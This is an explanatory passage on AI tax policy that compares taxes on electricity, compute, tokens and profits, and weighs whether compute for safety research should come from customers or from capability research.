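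| Profits | Little change in computing | Company accounts | Report profits in low-tax countries |

A data center's total electricity use is easy to measure, but the share that goes to AI is hard to determine. Faivre and Cen ask whether the power behind a search engine counts as AI-related if the results later become training data. A government that wants to relieve the grid can ignore this question and tax all the electricity a data center uses. If it used the same tax to slow AI, it would also be taxing email and online shopping.

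A tax on compute would target AI development more directly. If it applied only to rented compute, companies would have a reason to build their own data centers, so it would have to cover internal use too. Because internal use has no market price, Faivre and Cen suggest a fixed charge per unit. If the unit is a calculation, the tax encourages companies to find more efficient algorithms. This can work against a policy meant to slow AI, because the same algorithms can improve the next frontier model.

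A profits tax changes companies' decisions least because, in principle, the plan that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to reach the companies that gain most from large models, but acknowledge that such a tax does not distinguish harmful uses from beneficial ones.

Taxes on scarce inputs such as land and energy have a similar limitation. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of ways to share the gains from AI, explains that these inputs are attractive to tax because AI needs them and companies cannot easily replace them or move them abroad. Land is especially suitable because its supply is fixed, so taxing it hardly distorts the economy, but for the same reason the tax hardly slows AI.

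The survey also discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's scenario, for countries to cap the production of compute and robots, auction tradable permits, and share the revenue among citizens. Companies would have to buy permits before building, so the charge would be harder to evade than a tax on finished data centers. But permit holders could still use the chips for any kind of research.

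### Taxing tokens

Most of the American proposals of 2026 would tax the use of AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10 percent surcharge to help displaced workers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the idea of a 3 percent levy on revenue from model use.

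Cuban's critics object that a token is only an accounting unit. Developers decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. One critic also says that prices per token have fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge that was reasonable at first would soon be far higher than the price.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) avoids the second problem by proposing a tax set as a percentage of the price. Countries would collect the tax where the customer is, so those without AI companies could also raise revenue. To catch companies that under-report, cloud providers would check token counts in three stages. They would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, they would charge for the average number of tokens such a model uses. As a last resort, auditors would examine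 how the model produced its output. The first two methods do not work reliably yet, so for now the system would depend on the third, which companies are likely to resist because it exposes their trade secrets.

A percentage tax makes the token count less important, because a tax authority could check customers' bills as it does for an ordinary sales tax. The count matters more when there is no bill, such as when a company runs an open model on its own chips. Irwin and colleagues consider this problem unsolved and suggest that an international registry of advanced chips might help.

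Following Diamond and Mirrlees, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt chatbots sold to other businesses. This avoids distorting production, but it also exempts a company that replaces its support staff with a chatbot, which is the kind of use that worries most supporters of a token tax.

A token tax is poorly suited to slowing frontier research because it doesn't apply to most of the work of developing a model. It could even shift compute towards research. Suppose a laboratory divides its compute equally between customers and research, and passes on a 10 percent token tax in full. With an elasticity of demand of 1.1, customers use about 10 percent fewer tokens. If the laboratory gives the freed chips to its researchers, their compute rises by about 10 percent. The laboratory's revenue after tax also falls by about 10 percent, so it may be able to afford less compute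 later.

### Charging developers different prices

One way to make an input policy selective is to charge developers different prices for compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a government that can do this. In the model, each developer pays a single price for all its compute and decides how to divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of the total performance of all developers.

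Let Xₚ be the compute a developer spends on performance and Xₛ the compute it spends on safety. Performance p and safety s are

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how strongly each responds to compute. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. The developer avoids causing a disaster with probability s / (1 + s), so if s is 4, the chance of avoiding one is 80 percent.

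When the developers are identical, raising the price for everyone makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. If a price increase leads a developer to halve its work on both safety and performance, the reduced safety research makes the model more dangerous, but the lower performance makes it easier to control. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the second effect is larger, and an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 83 percent. If θ is 0.5 instead, that chance falls to 77 percent. A uniform compute tax could therefore make AI more dangerous even as it slowed progress. No good estimate of θ exists for frontier models.

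Subsidizing compute for a single developer can also increase the danger. A small subsidy often does, because it intensifies competition. A very large one puts the favored developer so far ahead that it can stop racing and spend heavily on safety. This benefit of a large subsidy depends on the assumption that the prize for winning is fixed. If a better model earned more even without rivals, the winner would have a reason to keep improving its model's performance.

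Subsidizing the developer that cares most about safety may make the race less safe, because its rivals may respond by cutting corners and the favored developer may not do enough extra safety work to make up for this. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of numbers, so they are not proven results. They still show that a government would need to know a good deal about the race before choosing whom to subsidize.

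Pricing compute by its use would be more direct. A government could tax capability research and exempt safety research, but companies would then have a reason to relabel capability research as safety research. If a laboratory spent $10 billion a year on capability research and the tax were 20 percent, relabeling a tenth of that work would save it $200 million a year.

Faivre and Cen discuss avoiding labels by lowering the tax for companies whose models do well on safety tests. This rewards results instead of declared intentions, but companies could learn to pass the tests without making their models much safer.

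### Spending the revenue on safety

A uniform tax can still favor safety research if the government spends the revenue on it. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research.

Taxes that would hardly slow AI could fund much of such work. In 2026 the US government budgeted up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its office for testing AI models. The one-cent electricity tax proposed by Representative Salinas would raise seven times as much each year from Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data center alone. A 1 percent tax on Nvidia's data center sales in its latest quarter would have raised about $1.1 billion, and much of that would probably have come from Nvidia's own profits.

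*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that the world spends far too little on AI safety. It calculates that even with a low estimate of the risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to eliminate it. But this figure is the value of removing the risk completely, so it can't show how much risk an extra billion dollars of research would remove.

Legislators can spend the revenue from a tax on anything unless the law reserves it for safety research. Faivre and Cen cite as a precedent for this the fees that American tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation. Safety projects would also have to use the money to buy chips and hire researchers. When chips are in short supply, any extra compute for safety has to come from other users.

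### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

Gan compares two ways a laboratory can free up compute for safety, by serving customers less or by doing less capability research. Gan measures the cost of each as the value of the services customers lose.

New capabilities arrive on time if the compute comes from customers. Each percentage point taken from capability research instead delays the end of Gan's 18-month period by about three days. This gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each advance. The world also spends longer at each dangerous stage, but the overall reduction in risk is still 25 percent greater than when the compute comes from customers.

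But the delay also affects customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute freed when capability research ends. In the baseline, Gan assumes that all this compute can then serve customers, which would raise their share from 45 to 95 percent. Customers lose so much by waiting for it that taking compute from them, rather than from capability research, reduces risk by about a third more for each unit of services lost. If customers could not use the freed compute, taking compute from capability research would be the better choice.

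In the baseline, customers lose 11.5 percent of their services during the 18 months, and safety's share of compute rises from 5 to about 15 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent, or to about 51 percent if the laboratory does more of the safety work early. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario and, like the benefit of safety research, rests on that group's judgments. The comparison between the two sources is more useful than the probabilities.

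Even that comparison depends on how much of a laboratory's compute goes to capability research. If the share is above 64 percent, taking a little away causes less delay, and research becomes the better source. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 served paying customers. That suggests taking the compute from capability research, but the remaining 73 percent or more also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

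How customers value AI also matters. If they value their first few requests much more than their last, taking away a large part of their compute hurts them a lot, which favors taking compute from research instead. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of demand suggests that customers do value AI this way. A larger safety program also favors taking compute from research, because each further cut hurts customers more than the one before.

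On current evidence, the case for taking compute for safety research from capability research looks somewhat stronger, at least for a laboratory like Anthropic. A token tax that paid for safety research would do roughly the opposite, since customers would bear the cost. But Gan's model covers only one laboratory and represents its rivals as a limit on how long that laboratory can delay. A company that slowed its own research might lose the lead to a less careful one.

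### Telling safety research from capability research

Any rule that treats safety research differently from other AI research requires someone to tell the two apart. Cloud providers can often see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that does not show what the work is for. Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but Gan notes that the estimate is based on best-effort labels for a single week.

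Better records would not solve the whole problem, because some research advances both safety and capabilities. Training models on human feedback made them less likely to give harmful answers and much more useful to customers. Research on how models reason might help a developer detect deception, or fix mistakes that limit what a model can do.

In Gan's simulations, a regulator who must fix the shares of compute before knowing how well safety research works does almost as well as one who knows, provided the research does not also advance capabilities. If it does, the probability of catastrophe can end up about six percentage points higher than necessary. Customers give up less when safety work also speeds up capability research, so the regulator could have set aside more compute for it.

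Companies' voluntary commitments have not settled how to divide compute between safety and other work. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed with the White House to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but the agreement does not set aside any compute for safety.

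A government could tax all the compute that a company does not bill to customers. Officials would then not have to judge each of the company's projects, and the company could no longer reduce its tax by relabelling its research. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on such compute, with 6 percent going to safety. A 10 percent tax would raise $1 billion, of which only $60 million would come from safety work. If the government gave the whole $1 billion to safety researchers outside the company, they would receive more than the $600 million the company had been spending on safety. However, the tax would also apply to compute that serves free users, and officials would still have to decide which outside projects deserved grants.
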